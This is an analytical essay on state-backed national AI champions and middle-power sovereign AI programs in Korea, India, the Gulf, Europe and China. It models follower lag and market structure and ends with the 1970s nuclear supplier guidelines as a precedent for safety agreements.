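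All this was cheap. The three remaining teams each get about 1,000 Nvidia processors for the second half of 2026, worth roughly 40 billion won ($30 million) per team in rent (Ahn 2026, *120 Billion Won of GPU Support for Three "National AI" Teams*). SK Telecom's previous model, with 519 billion parameters, took about 73 days of initial training on 1,024 to 1,536 processors that the company had obtained itself, which comes to $3.6–5.4 million at $2 per chip-hour. A telephone company can now train a large model from scratch, but not one as good as the leading models.

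By September the ministry doubted its own plan. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had said the evaluation system was out of step with global standards. Officials were considering a separate company to build a frontier model, and press reports suggested they might drop the final evaluation, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. Officials said the world's leading models had advanced faster than expected. Han Dong-hoon, an opposition lawmaker, replied that American and Chinese AI was already advancing when the project began.

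The ministry kept the contest, which should produce two winners in February 2027, and added a frontier program worth 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) that starts a month later. It will invest the money as equity, and companies must match it. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that about 3.9 trillion won is for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors and the rest is for training data. That is about $290,000 a processor, roughly three times what Leicht allows for a chip and its share of a data center, so the budget presumably covers much else.

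Ryu explained the change in an interview, saying companies and experts had told the ministry that a country could not close the gap by handing out a thousand processors at a time and should concentrate its resources. He also lowered the goal. He considered it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with American companies, but thought Korea could hope to come close to China's best open models (Ahn, 2026, *Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung: The Foundation Model Project Will Continue*). Within 16 months, the government had multiplied its budget and stopped aiming for the frontier.

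Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University questions whether the older project still has a purpose, because ministries and companies will prefer the frontier program's model if it succeeds (Lee 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). The losing teams have found other public work. A Naver Cloud consortium won a state contract for a cybersecurity model (The Korea Herald 2026, *Naver Cloud selected for govt.-backed cybersecurity AI model project*). Kakao, which never got into the contest, will run one of three free AI services that the government plans to offer every citizen (Nam 2026, *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*). Those services could show which Korean models people like, but because they are free, they will provide less evidence of whether anyone would pay for them.

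### How far behind the best sovereign model is

Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in August 2026, and no model from outside the United States and China ranked higher. It ranked ahead of every model from Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada, which both had years more experience and far more money.

None of the three surviving Korean teams can have met the original 95 percent target on this index. The best of them scored 37, and even 95 percent of Motif's score would be 44.7. Nine entries ranked above Motif's, which would have met the target only if the world's leading model had scored 49.5 or less. These percentages are only a rough guide, since a model that scores 95 percent as high as another may still fail at the difficult tasks for which customers pay most. A model's rank also doesn't show how many months it is behind.

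Meeting the new Korean target would still leave a gap with American models, because China's best open models were well behind them in the government cybersecurity tests of July 2026. A program that matched Kimi K3 would still be weak in cybersecurity, where the June restrictions made allies feel most exposed.

Still, the small startup Motif came tenth with modest computing power. This supports the view that followers can learn a lot from published research and open weights, much as Korean memory makers learned from licensed designs. The result is harder to credit to the state, because Motif had developed models before it joined the contest and had been in it for only six months.

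### Models for particular uses: India and Switzerland

India has 11 projects in the index, more than any other country. The government approved its IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years. Much of the money goes into a pool of processors that startups and universities can rent cheaply. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) reports that the pool held 38,000 processors by early 2026, all from American suppliers. The pool has therefore reduced what Indian developers pay for foreign chips without making the country less reliant on them.

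Sarvam AI, a startup in Bengaluru, is the best-known beneficiary. In 2025 it released a model adapted from one of Mistral's, and many Indian commentators asked why a sovereign project had started from a French model. It then trained models from scratch on processors from the mission and presented the largest, with 105 billion parameters, at the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026. Sarvam concentrates on India's 22 official languages and on speech, which matters because many Indians would rather talk than type. Schools and health services use its systems, and rural patients can book appointments and get medical advice through WhatsApp.

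These users need a model that understands their dialect, works over a poor connection and costs little to run, not the most capable model in the world. Sarvam could succeed with such a model while staying well behind the frontier, as Taiwan's first chip factory did with watch chips. The risk for Sarvam is that American and Chinese models are also improving in Indian languages and cost Indian taxpayers nothing to develop.

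Switzerland's Apertus has produced a clearer result. Its developers published the training data and code as well as the weights. It comes in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and is well below the frontier. The canton of Ticino fine-tuned it to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the fine-tuned model does this better than Llama Scout, an open-weight model from Meta. Officials could not have sent those documents to a foreign service, so the frontier models were not a real alternative.

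### The large spenders: the Gulf states and Japan

The UAE has reportedly spent $148 billion on AI at home and abroad since the start of 2024, according to Joshi, which is nearly a third of Leicht's total. The money has gone to data centers and shares in American companies as well as models, but the country has no frontier developer. The UAE's main vehicle is G42, a technology group chaired by the national security adviser. In September 2025 G42 and a state university released K2 Think, a flagship reasoning model. Despite its wealth, the country found it quicker to build on a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, than to start from scratch.

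Investment in AI has given the United Arab Emirates more influence than independence. G42 worked with both American and Chinese suppliers until the United States tightened export restrictions in 2023 because of its Chinese ties. G42 then reduced its Chinese business and accepted American security standards in return for chips. Joshi thinks the investment gives Abu Dhabi leverage in Washington, because it hosts American supercomputers and owns stakes in American firms. The investment also makes the country useful to others. Under a February 2026 agreement, G42 will build an AI supercomputer in India with chips from the American company Cerebras, and Indian law will govern the supercomputer. Joshi calls such arrangements managed interdependence.

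Saudi Arabia has followed a similar path. Its state model for Arabic, ALLaM, started from Llama. In 2025 its sovereign wealth fund created Humain, a company that builds data centers and develops models. In November 2025 the U.S. Commerce Department approved chip sales to Humain and G42, up to the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 processors each. Neither company could have expanded on that scale without that approval.

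Japan began by supporting many developers. From 2024, its GENIAC program paid for computing time for about 10 developers in its first round, 20 in its second and 24 in its third. In late 2025, the Japanese press reported a much larger plan, in which the economy ministry would spend about ¥1 trillion ($6.4 billion) over five years on a new company led by SoftBank and the AI developer Preferred Networks. The company would train a model with a trillion parameters, partly for use in robots. The Noetra consortium has the same focus on robots and industry, where Japanese manufacturers own data that American developers lack.

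Japan and South Korea both started with many small grants and moved to one large investment within about two years. Officials in both countries concluded, probably correctly, that small grants could never produce a leading model. But they gave up some of the competition that had disciplined their chip and computer makers.

### Europe, Britain and Canada

Mistral is the closest thing Europe has to a champion, although private investors provided most of its money. Former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded it in Paris in 2023. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, including €1.3 billion from ASML, at a valuation of €11.7 billion. French ministers promote it, and the state's investment bank owns a stake.

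Developers in Denmark, Bulgaria and Poland also built national models on Mistral's open weights. But after Poland's model was announced in February 2025, no new project in the index started from a Mistral model for the rest of that year, while four started from Qwen. Europe's newer projects, such as Spain's ALIA, mostly train from scratch. One of them, OpenEuroLLM, divides a €37.4 million budget among about twenty organizations, the arrangement Tan and colleagues criticized.

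Germany's national champion in AI was Aleph Alpha, founded in Heidelberg in 2019. It announced more than $500 million in funding in 2023, though much of that was research money rather than ordinary investment. A year later it shifted from building large general models to helping companies and ministries use AI. In 2026 the Canadian developer Cohere agreed to buy it. Bull and ICL also came under foreign ownership, but Cohere is from another middle power, and the merger is so far the closest AI equivalent of the consolidation that produced Airbus.

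The European Union's five gigafactories are still plans. When the Commission asked for expressions of interest in 2025, it received 76, for sites in 16 member states. The responses show ample interest in hosting data centers but give little evidence of who would rent them. If governments spread the sites to satisfy as many member states as possible, they would repeat the quarrel over Galileo's control centers, and no single site would be large enough to train a leading model.

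Britain has mostly bought computing power. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, with about 5,400 Nvidia processors, opened fully in 2025, and the government set up a Sovereign AI unit with up to £500 million to back British companies. It also counted on private American investment, including Stargate UK, a data center project that OpenAI shelved in April 2026. The government had no claim on OpenAI and lost capacity it had already advertised.

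In 2024, Canada promised C$2 billion for computing and gave Cohere C$240 million of it. Cohere sells to businesses and governments that want to run models on their own machines, and does not try to match the leaders' most expensive models. It spends part of the subsidy on computing capacity from CoreWeave, an American data center company.

### China's national team and the outsiders

China is the only country besides the United States with several developers near the frontier, and its government chose champions. In November 2017 the science ministry named four companies to an AI "national team" and gave each a field: driverless cars for Baidu, smart cities for Alibaba, medical imaging for Tencent and speech for iFlytek. SenseTime joined in 2018 for computer vision, and the ministry added ten more companies in 2019, including Huawei.

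DeepSeek and Moonshot, the two developers that later most impressed foreigners, were not on the list because neither existed yet. Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and Yang Zhilin founded Moonshot the same year. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, came close enough to the leading American models to cause a stock market drop. Alibaba was the exception among the chosen firms, since its Qwen models became one of the most widely used open-weight families in the world. Baidu released a chatbot early but then fell behind.

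This is a poor record for picking winners, but the ministry was assigning applications that looked important in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, and was not trying to pick developers of general-purpose language models. Like the planners of Japan's Fifth Generation project, its officials had to bet on a direction before anyone knew which would matter. Their mistake was much smaller because the designation brought status but little money, and it did not stop anyone else from entering.

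The outsiders were not independent of the state either. Domestic developers had a protected market because American chatbots are not available in China. They hired graduates of public universities, and local governments invested in several rivals. Alibaba, a member of the national team, bought a large stake in Moonshot in 2024, so the team helped fund one of the firms that overtook it. Once DeepSeek succeeded, the leadership embraced it, and Liang met the premier in January 2025. Support for the whole industry seems to have worked better than support for named firms.

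A middle power can only partly copy China, which had room for many attempts because of its huge home market and many rich technology companies. South Korea came closest, with five teams, and there too an outsider, admitted only to fill a vacancy, produced the best-scoring model. Both cases suggest that governments should keep entry open after choosing their first champions.

### Sovereignty as a product

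Most programs depend on foreign suppliers, which now sell to governments worried about that dependence. Nvidia reportedly earns about $30 billion a year from sovereign AI, 14 percent of its revenue, according to the Stanford study *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026). It has supplied or supported complete data centers in 25 countries. OpenAI has 18 national partnerships, in which it adapts its models to local languages but keeps control of the weights.

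Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that these offers shift dependence rather than remove it, and that critics have reason to call some of them "sovereignty washing." They cite Microsoft's and Amazon's promises to go to court if ordered to suspend cloud service in Europe, which imply that such orders are possible. A fully disconnected installation can survive a cutoff for some time, but a customer who has written software for Nvidia's chips would find it costly to switch to another make. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) adds that governments risk paying for duplicate capacity or for equipment that nobody uses.

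Still, a country that depends on foreign chips is less vulnerable than one that depends on a foreign service. If Washington had extended the June 2026 order to every American model, a ministry running open weights on its own Nvidia processors would have been unaffected. A ban on chip sales would do harm more slowly, since installed processors would keep working for three to seven years. Meinhardt and colleagues also acknowledge that many developers in poorer countries first used advanced processors through these deals.

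The usual reply to the critics is that a weaker model under national control is still worth having. Bae argues that industry needs models suited to each field in cost, speed and security, not necessarily giant frontier systems. Ticino's translations partly support this, since they show that a home-trained model can beat Llama Scout, an American model that the canton could also have run on its own machines. But much stronger open-weight models now exist, most of them Chinese, and a government that hosted one would get better performance for less money. A country that trains from scratch must therefore do so because it distrusts what foreign developers put into their models, because its language is poorly served, or because it expects developers to stop releasing open weights.

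## Economic models of catching up and of how many producers survive

South Korea's officials gave up on matching the American leaders within 16 months, but one program is weak evidence of how far behind a well-run follower would stay. Economists have studied how latecomers catch up and, separately, how many firms can survive in an industry whose research costs keep rising. Together, these studies allow a rough forecast for an AI champion.

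### What latecomers gain

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued in the 1950s and 1960s that a country that industrializes late can grow faster than the pioneers did, because it can borrow technology that took others decades to develop and build the newest kind of factory at once. But it needs substitutes for things the pioneers accumulated slowly, above all private capital. Large banks provided capital in nineteenth-century Germany, and the state did so in Russia. A national champion such as POSCO is a later example of such a substitute.

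These advantages are greatest when the target is fixed, as it is for a government that wants only a fallback model. A government that wants to reach the frontier faces higher costs if it waits. Leicht, interviewed by Reed (2026), expects the $500 billion cost of a middle-power frontier developer to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay.

In *Catch-up Cycles and Changes in Industrial Leadership*, Keun Lee and Franco Malerba (2017) asked when a latecomer can take the lead instead of just narrowing the gap. They describe three kinds of "window of opportunity": a new technology that makes the leader's experience less valuable, a change in demand, and a change in government policy. The latecomer also has to respond well to the window, and the leader badly. For example, Samsung kept building memory factories through a slump in demand while its Japanese rivals cut back. The June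 2026 directive may have opened a small window in AI by creating customers who want a supplier outside the United States.

The rise of large language models gave new entrants a much bigger opening. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months its Grok-2 model ranked in the top three on a popular leaderboard. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites this as a sign that anyone willing to spend enough could enter the market. But entry was cheap then. The paper estimates that the compute for training Gemini Ultra, a leading model of 2023, cost about $130 million.

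In *Import Imperatives* (2026), Leicht doubts that another such shift would help a middle power, because scale also helps in the search for new methods and the leading developers have already introduced several without losing their lead. In Lee and Malerba's cases, leaders often fell behind because they were committed to the old technology. AI leaders are less committed to one method, since a data center that trains today's models could probably also train a different kind of neural network.

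### How far behind a follower arrives

Suppose a leader trains a model with an amount of compute C. Researchers keep finding more efficient methods, so the compute needed to match that model halves every h months. After t months it has fallen to C × 2^(−t/h). A follower with 1/R of the leader's compute can match the model when this amount equals C/R, so the delay is

t = h × log₂(R)

Here log₂(R) is the number of doublings between the follower's compute and the leader's, which is 3 when R is 8. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that h is about eight months, so a follower with an eighth of the leader's compute would arrive about 24 months later.

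If the follower's compute also doubles every g months, the delay becomes log₂(R) ÷ (1/h + 1/g). With yearly doubling, it falls to about 14 months.

The value of h is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a yearly efficiency improvement of two to six times, which implies that h is between 4.6 and 12 months. A follower with an eighth of the compute and no growth in it would arrive after 14 to 36 months.

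Meanwhile, the leader trains larger models. The same report estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. The table assumes that the leader keeps up this pace, h is eight months, and the follower starts with an eighth of the leader's compute.

| Growth of the follower's compute | Months to match the leader's current model | Extra months to match the leader's model of a year later |
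|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 19 |
| 1.5-fold a year (a flat budget and cheaper chips) | 17 | 10 |
| Twofold a year | 14 | 6 |
| Fivefold a year | 9 | 0 |

By this formula, a fast follower can stay a fixed time behind only if its compute grows as fast as the leader's.

The formula fits the early history of the market fairly well. Korinek and Vipra report that by November 2024, 20 months after the original GPT-4's release, 16 developers had released models that ranked above it. If h is eight months, a developer would by then have needed about a sixth of GPT-4's compute. Many of the 16 plausibly had about that much, although some had more. The ranking also measured only which answers users preferred, not success at difficult work.

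To judge what such a delay means in practice, we can use *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, in which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They then related the scale to the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long a person would need. They estimate that a year of progress at the frontier multiplies that length by about 7.6. At that rate, a follower 14 months behind would handle tasks about an eleventh as long as the leader's. If the leader's model could do two days of skilled work unaided, the follower's could do about an hour and a half. The estimate comes from models released up to 2025, so it may not hold for much longer tasks.

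### What could lengthen the lag

The formula counts only compute, but a leader may also have methods that nobody else knows. If those methods made its compute twice as productive, the follower would in effect face a ratio of 16 instead of 8 and would arrive another eight months later. Korinek and Vipra note that developers shared their findings fairly freely until ChatGPT appeared in 2022 and then largely stopped. Leicht thinks the main way left to learn the leaders' methods is to hire their researchers. That could soon stop working, because companies increasingly restrict who knows what, and AI agents reduce the need to share information among staff.

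Better methods may also help large developers more than small ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, examined an estimate that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time and measured how much extra compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested this way gave less than a tenfold gain. Most of the progress they could explain came from replacing the older LSTM design with the Transformer, which today's language models use. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, as it needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one.

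A small laboratory may therefore gain much less from a decade of progress than the headline figure implies. But the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the results for frontier models are extrapolations. A follower with an eighth of the leader's compute is probably close enough to get most of the benefit, but the problem is more serious for a ministry that funds training runs a thousandth the size of the leader's.

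The evidence on discovering new methods is more favorable to followers. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in two open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with only eight Nvidia H100 processors. A small team can thus make useful discoveries, even if getting their full value takes a large training run. The list includes only published methods, however, so it doesn't show how much compute the leaders' secret methods required.

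Followers have also shortened their lag through distillation, which requires access to the leader's model. *Against Comparative Advantage*, a 2026 blog post on middle-power AI policy, reports that Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, research organizations and startups to prevent distillation.

The largest uncertainty is how much the leaders' own AI speeds up their research. Korinek and Vipra noted in 2024 that AI already generated more than a quarter of the new code at Google. According to Leicht, by June 2026 AI agents did much of the work in a leading laboratory, including writing and running the code, while people mostly came up with ideas.

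A developer with better internal models improves its next model faster, which Korinek and Vipra call an intelligence feedback loop. That developer can keep extending its lead as long as further progress does not become too difficult too quickly. Writing code faster does not speed up research by the same amount, since a team may still have to wait for chips or experimental results. Suppose the leader's methods improved fourfold a year and the follower's improved 2.8-fold, which is the rate if the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. If the follower's compute did not grow, the difference in methods alone would add four months to its lag every year.

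A follower could reduce this disadvantage by buying the leaders' agents, as Leicht proposes, but the leaders may refuse to sell, or may sell much weaker agents than they use themselves. Leicht concludes that being a permanent fast follower is unstable, because the follower will never have good enough agents of its own to keep pace.

### Is a fast follower worth having?

Leicht thinks second-best models protect nobody if access to the best models is cut off, because a fast follower needs a frontier it can see, an affordable way to chase it, and a use for the result. Locking away the best models would hide the frontier and remove much of the use for the follower's model. *Import Imperatives* also describes a political risk. A government that has spent a few hundred million on a champion may be reluctant to admit failure and keep waiting for results while better options disappear. It may also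 pressure its own companies to use a weaker product.

*Against Comparative Advantage* takes the opposite view and recommends state-backed laboratories that would improve on the best open-weight models and provide an "always-on fallback." Its author worked on the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, which decided that a British model would be a poor use of public money. The post accepts that middle powers cannot match the frontier and should keep buying American AI, but it argues that access can get worse without being cut off completely, for example through smaller usage limits or slower service. American developers may also stop publishing strong open-weight models, and Chinese ones may contain hidden behaviors that testers cannot reliably find.

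Leicht's own advice is closer to this than the dispute suggests. *Import Imperatives* separates the risks that suppliers raise prices, ration access, or cut it off. Switching between suppliers deals with price increases, and spreading computing capacity across several countries helps with rationing. For a cutoff, Leicht recommends secure domestic data centers for national security work and a fast follower such as Mistral, which European allies could share as a fallback. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much to pay for that fallback and how much protection to expect.

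A fallback AI system can reduce the concessions a foreign government could demand by threatening a cutoff, even if nobody uses the fallback. Suppose frontier AI is worth $100 billion a year to a country and the best fallback is worth $60 billion. The foreign government could then demand concessions worth up to $40 billion, compared with $100 billion if the country had no fallback. But if a free open-weight model would already be worth $55 billion, building a sovereign one adds only $5 billion. And if frontier AI came to be worth $300 billion a year while the fallback rose to $80 billion, the country's exposure would grow to $220 billion.

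Leicht expects the value of being at the frontier to rise quickly, which would make any fallback less useful, while *Against Comparative Advantage* predicts that the supply of good open-weight models will dry up, which would make a sovereign model more useful. Both could be right, in which case a government would still gain from a fallback but could not rely on it in cybersecurity or defense. The blog post is weakest here, because it recommends the fallback for fields where small differences in capability matter, and a lagging model will do worst in those fields.

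### Why a bigger market need not hold more producers

AI may become a far larger industry without supporting more developers. John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) explains why some industries do not support more producers as they grow. Sunk costs are those a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market, such as the price of a specialized factory.

In a standard model, each firm pays a fixed sunk cost F to enter an industry and then decides how much to sell. When N equal firms share total spending S, each keeps a fraction 1/N of its sales after running costs, so its profit before the entry cost is S/N². Firms enter until that profit only just covers F, which gives N = √(S/F). If entry costs $1 billion, the market holds 10 firms when buyers spend $100 billion and 20 when they spend $400 billion.

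In some industries, however, firms can spend more to make a better product, and buyers prefer the best one. A larger market makes this spending more rewarding, so every firm raises it. Sutton called such spending an endogenous sunk cost, because firms choose how much to spend. As the market grows, research spending therefore rises instead of the number of firms.

Suppose that doubling a product's quality, as buyers value it, multiplies the research cost by 2^γ. *The Biotechnology Sector* (Sheldon, 2008) sets out Sutton's solution to this version of the model. In a very large market, it reduces to (N − 1)²/N = γ/2, so the number of firms, N, no longer depends on the size of the market. If γ is 2, so that doubling quality takes four times the spending, the market holds 2.6 firms. It holds 3.7 if γ is 4 and 6.9 if γ is 10.

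*Endogenous Sunk Cost, Quality Competition and Welfare* (Ford and Stern, 2011) gives an example with γ at 2 in which a market of size 1,000 holds about three firms. A market 100 times as large would hold 31 firms if sunk costs were fixed, but still fewer than three if firms spent on quality. Buyers gain from the growth anyway, because quality rises much faster than price. A government that wants another producer in such an industry would therefore need a reason other than helping consumers, such as security of supply.

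Evidence from several industries supports the theory. Symeonidis found that larger markets in British manufacturing were less concentrated where sunk costs were fixed, but that this did not hold where firms spent heavily on research or advertising. Sheldon applied the theory to genetically modified crops. Research costs rose sharply in the 1990s, larger companies bought many of the original startups, and six firms have run more than 80 percent of American crop trials since 1998.

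Nobody has measured γ for AI, but the 3.5-fold yearly growth in the cost of a frontier training run gives a rough idea of it. If buyers valued each year's best model twice as much as the previous year's, γ would be about 1.8 and the market would hold two or three firms. If they valued it only 20 percent more, γ would be about 6.9 and the market would hold about five, because more producers survive when customers care less about small improvements.

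Sutton's later work describes an exception. If research leads to separate kinds of product that are poor substitutes for one another, many firms can survive by specializing. Ho and colleagues' results suggest that general-purpose models mostly do not fit this exception. A single capability number predicted most of the variation in benchmark scores, at least on tests that many models had taken. There was some specialization. Anthropic's models were better at coding than their overall capability implied, and Google's were better than implied at a test involving images. Models for Indian speech or Japanese robots may be different enough to form markets of their own.

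### How many frontier developers there are now

Forecasts for AI have changed quickly. When GPT-4 had a clear lead, Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, expected a strong tendency toward natural monopoly at the frontier, meaning that one firm could serve the market more cheaply than several, and intense competition behind it. Their 2024 revision describes fierce competition at the frontier too. Users preferred OpenAI's top model to Google's only 55 percent of the time, and prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

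Korinek and Vipra still thought concentration could come later. Rising development costs reduce the number of producers a market of a given size can support, but the market is also growing, and Korinek and Vipra could not say whether costs or the market would grow faster. They compared AI with online platforms, where many entrants lost money for years before a few survivors became dominant. Several smaller AI companies had already given up independent development. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, including its co-founders, and paid $650 million for a license to its technology.

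Market shares have since become more even. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that OpenAI's share of the market for model services fell from 65 percent to 34 percent in three years, while the share of China's DeepSeek rose from zero to 13 percent in 18 months. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares, fell 54 percent from 4,558, which is equivalent to going from 2.2 equal-sized firms to 4.8. The four largest firms still had 81 percent of sales.

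The number of frontier developers depends on how close a model must be to the best one to count as frontier. The OECD counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024, but most are far from the frontier. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) counts three major companies selling model access to businesses in April 2026. By mid-2026, *The Warring States Period*, an analysis for investors, counted five credible competitors in the United States after new releases from Meta and xAI. On a strict count, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were the only frontier developers in late 2026. A looser count adds Meta and xAI. Several Chinese developers are some months behind, and no middle power has a frontier developer.

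The growth from one clear leader to between three and five seems to contradict the prediction of a natural monopoly. It is consistent with Sutton's theory, which allows a handful of firms, but also with an industry that has not yet reached its shakeout. Leicht takes xAI's decision to rent computing capacity to Anthropic as a sign that there is little business in being second-best.

### Four outcomes of state entry

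A champion may enter a market that already has as many firms as it can support. Suppose buyers spend 90 a year on frontier models and three firms each earn 90/3², or 10, before research costs of 10, so they break even. If a government brings in an equally good fourth firm, each firm earns 90/4², or 5.6, before research costs and loses 4.4 a year after them. The government can cover its champion's loss, but the other three firms still have to decide whether to stay in the market.

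| Outcome | Effect on the number of frontier developers | When it is likely |
|---|---|---|
| One more lasting frontier developer | One more | The state keeps matching the leaders' spending, or the champion wins enough customers |
| A subsidized laggard | None | The state pays a fraction of the leaders' costs and guarantees some sales |
| A merger of national projects | None, or one more if the merged firm catches up | Each project is too small, and governments accept shared control |
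| Displacement of an incumbent | None, or one fewer if the champion later falls behind | The champion catches up, and the weakest rival's owner stops paying |

Adding a lasting competitor at the frontier would be expensive because the sponsors would have to keep paying after their champion caught up. The champion would also have trouble competing on price. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) estimates that a company buying new chips in 2026 faces 3.2 times the cost of an established rival running older chips it has already paid for. This somewhat overstates the disadvantage, since the rival also once paid full price for its chips. But it means that incumbents could keep cutting prices long after a new competitor had begun to lose money on every sale.

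A champion would find it easier to survive than to reach the frontier if politics divided the market. If Washington kept its best models at home, or middle powers reserved their own markets for a champion, the champion would no longer have to beat the American firms for customers. Separate markets can each support their own producers, as China's protected market does. But Sutton's model implies that firms in smaller markets spend less on research, so a champion whose market was a fifth the size of its rivals' would have about a fifth of their research budget. By the lag formula, it would stay about seven months behind if its compute grew as fast as the leaders', and fall steadily further behind if its compute grew more slowly.

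Of the possible outcomes, a subsidized laggard requires the least from a government. Guaranteed contracts keep the firm alive, as they did CII, but its budget is too small for it to catch up. The firm takes few customers from the leaders, so it leaves the frontier unchanged. Whether this is a failure depends on the sponsor's goal, since a cheap laggard may be a good fallback.

Merging national projects would shorten the lag. If five equal projects pooled their compute, the combined project would reach the same point about 19 months sooner than any of them alone, or 11 months sooner if its compute doubled every year. Leicht would buy existing companies such as Mistral and Cohere for their staff and technology and absorb them into a new organization, because top researchers no longer believe those companies can reach the frontier. *Against Comparative Advantage* proposes starting with national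 laboratories that cooperate informally and perhaps merge later, since governments would find it hard to agree on how to share the benefits. Starting separately is easier politically, but each laboratory would spend several years duplicating the others' work while the frontier advanced.

National champions displaced existing producers in airliners, where few firms could survive at a small scale, but hardly any in shipbuilding, which was split among many yards. AI's fixed costs are closer to those of airliners. However, the weakest American developers belong to Meta and SpaceX, which have other large businesses and could keep funding them through years of losses. Leicht also expects the US government to take stakes in American developers, which would make it harder to let one fail. A new champion would more likely displace private companies in its own region that need the same researchers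 and public contracts. Those companies are not frontier developers, so losing them would not reduce the number of frontier developers.

At the budgets governments have approved so far, the most likely outcome in the models is a subsidized laggard, followed by a merger of national projects. Spending on the scale of Leicht's plan would make a lasting frontier developer possible, especially in a divided market, but still unlikely. The plan would take four years to build about as much compute as one major American developer had already scheduled by mid-2026, and Leicht expects the American companies to add more. This ranking depends heavily on how fast the leaders' compute grows. If that growth slowed from fivefold to twofold a year, a follower that started with an eighth of the leaders' compute and doubled it every year would stay 14 months behind indefinitely. If the follower more than doubled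 its compute every year, it would eventually catch up.

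## Safety agreements between rival state-backed industries

An extra producer can affect safety as well as prices, because rivals competing for an order may take risks that endanger others. Governments backing competing national firms faced this problem in nuclear power and airliners, and they agreed on some common safety rules in both industries. They also tried to limit aircraft subsidies, but they still disagree about them after more than 40 years.

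### Nuclear exports after India's test

On May 18, 1974, India set off a nuclear explosion under the Rajasthan desert. Its scientists had made the plutonium in a research reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why was the NSG created?*, the test showed exporting countries that a buyer could misuse technology they had sold for peaceful purposes.

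A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Enrichment plants produce the uranium by raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing plants extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. Both kinds of plant also serve civilian nuclear power, and a country that owns them depends less on foreign fuel. That independence mattered more after 1974, when the United States ran short of enrichment capacity and stopped guaranteeing fuel for some planned foreign reactors, including Brazil's.

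Westinghouse and General Electric led the world market for reactors, but the US government did not let them sell enrichment or reprocessing plants, so European firms could compete by offering them. In June 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight reactors, along with enrichment and reprocessing plants. Kraftwerk Union, a joint venture of Siemens and AEG, would build the reactors. A French engineering firm, SGN, signed contracts for reprocessing plants in South Korea and Pakistan.

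A simple game explains why the exporters could all regret this competition and still find it hard to stop. Suppose two countries compete for a reactor order worth 10 in profit. Each has an even chance of winning, so its expected profit is 5. A country that adds a fuel plant to its offer wins the order unless the other does the same. But selling the fuel plant makes the buyer more likely to build a bomb, and that added risk is as bad for each exporter as losing 3 in profit. The table gives the first country's expected result.

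| First country's offer | Other country offers reactors only | Other country adds a fuel plant |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors only | 5 | −3 |
| Reactors and a fuel plant | 7 | 2 |

Each country does better by adding the fuel plant, whatever the other does, so both add it and each gets 2 instead of 5. Both would gain from an agreement to leave it out. But a third exporter outside the agreement could take the order and leave each member with −3, so the agreement has to cover nearly every possible seller.

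### The London guidelines

In 1974, Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, set out to negotiate an agreement among nuclear exporters to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The founding members of what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group were Canada, France, Japan, West Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative*. They began meeting in London in 1975. The two superpowers cooperated easily because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb.

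France was harder to bring in. It had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept international inspections. According to the National Security Archive, the group worked on a "lowest common denominator" basis to avoid isolating France. Members disagreed, among other things, about full-scope safeguards, which are inspections of all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, not only the imported ones. The group also left the Brazilian and Pakistani contracts to separate talks between the governments involved.

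In June 1976 the Nuclear Suppliers Group admitted five more countries, and Washington asked for lasting restraint on exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology. The American diplomat George Vest reported that the French supported a moratorium but the Germans were uneasy because of Brazil (*George Vest to the Secretary of State, 'London Nuclear Suppliers Meeting'*, 1976). The members settled on guidelines in September 1977 and published them early the next year. Buyers had to promise not to use their imports for any explosive and to accept inspections of them. The group's control list included enrichment and reprocessing technology, which earlier lists had left out, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*. Exporters agreed only to exercise restraint in selling this technology, not to ban sales, and each government could decide what restraint meant.

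### Which deals survived

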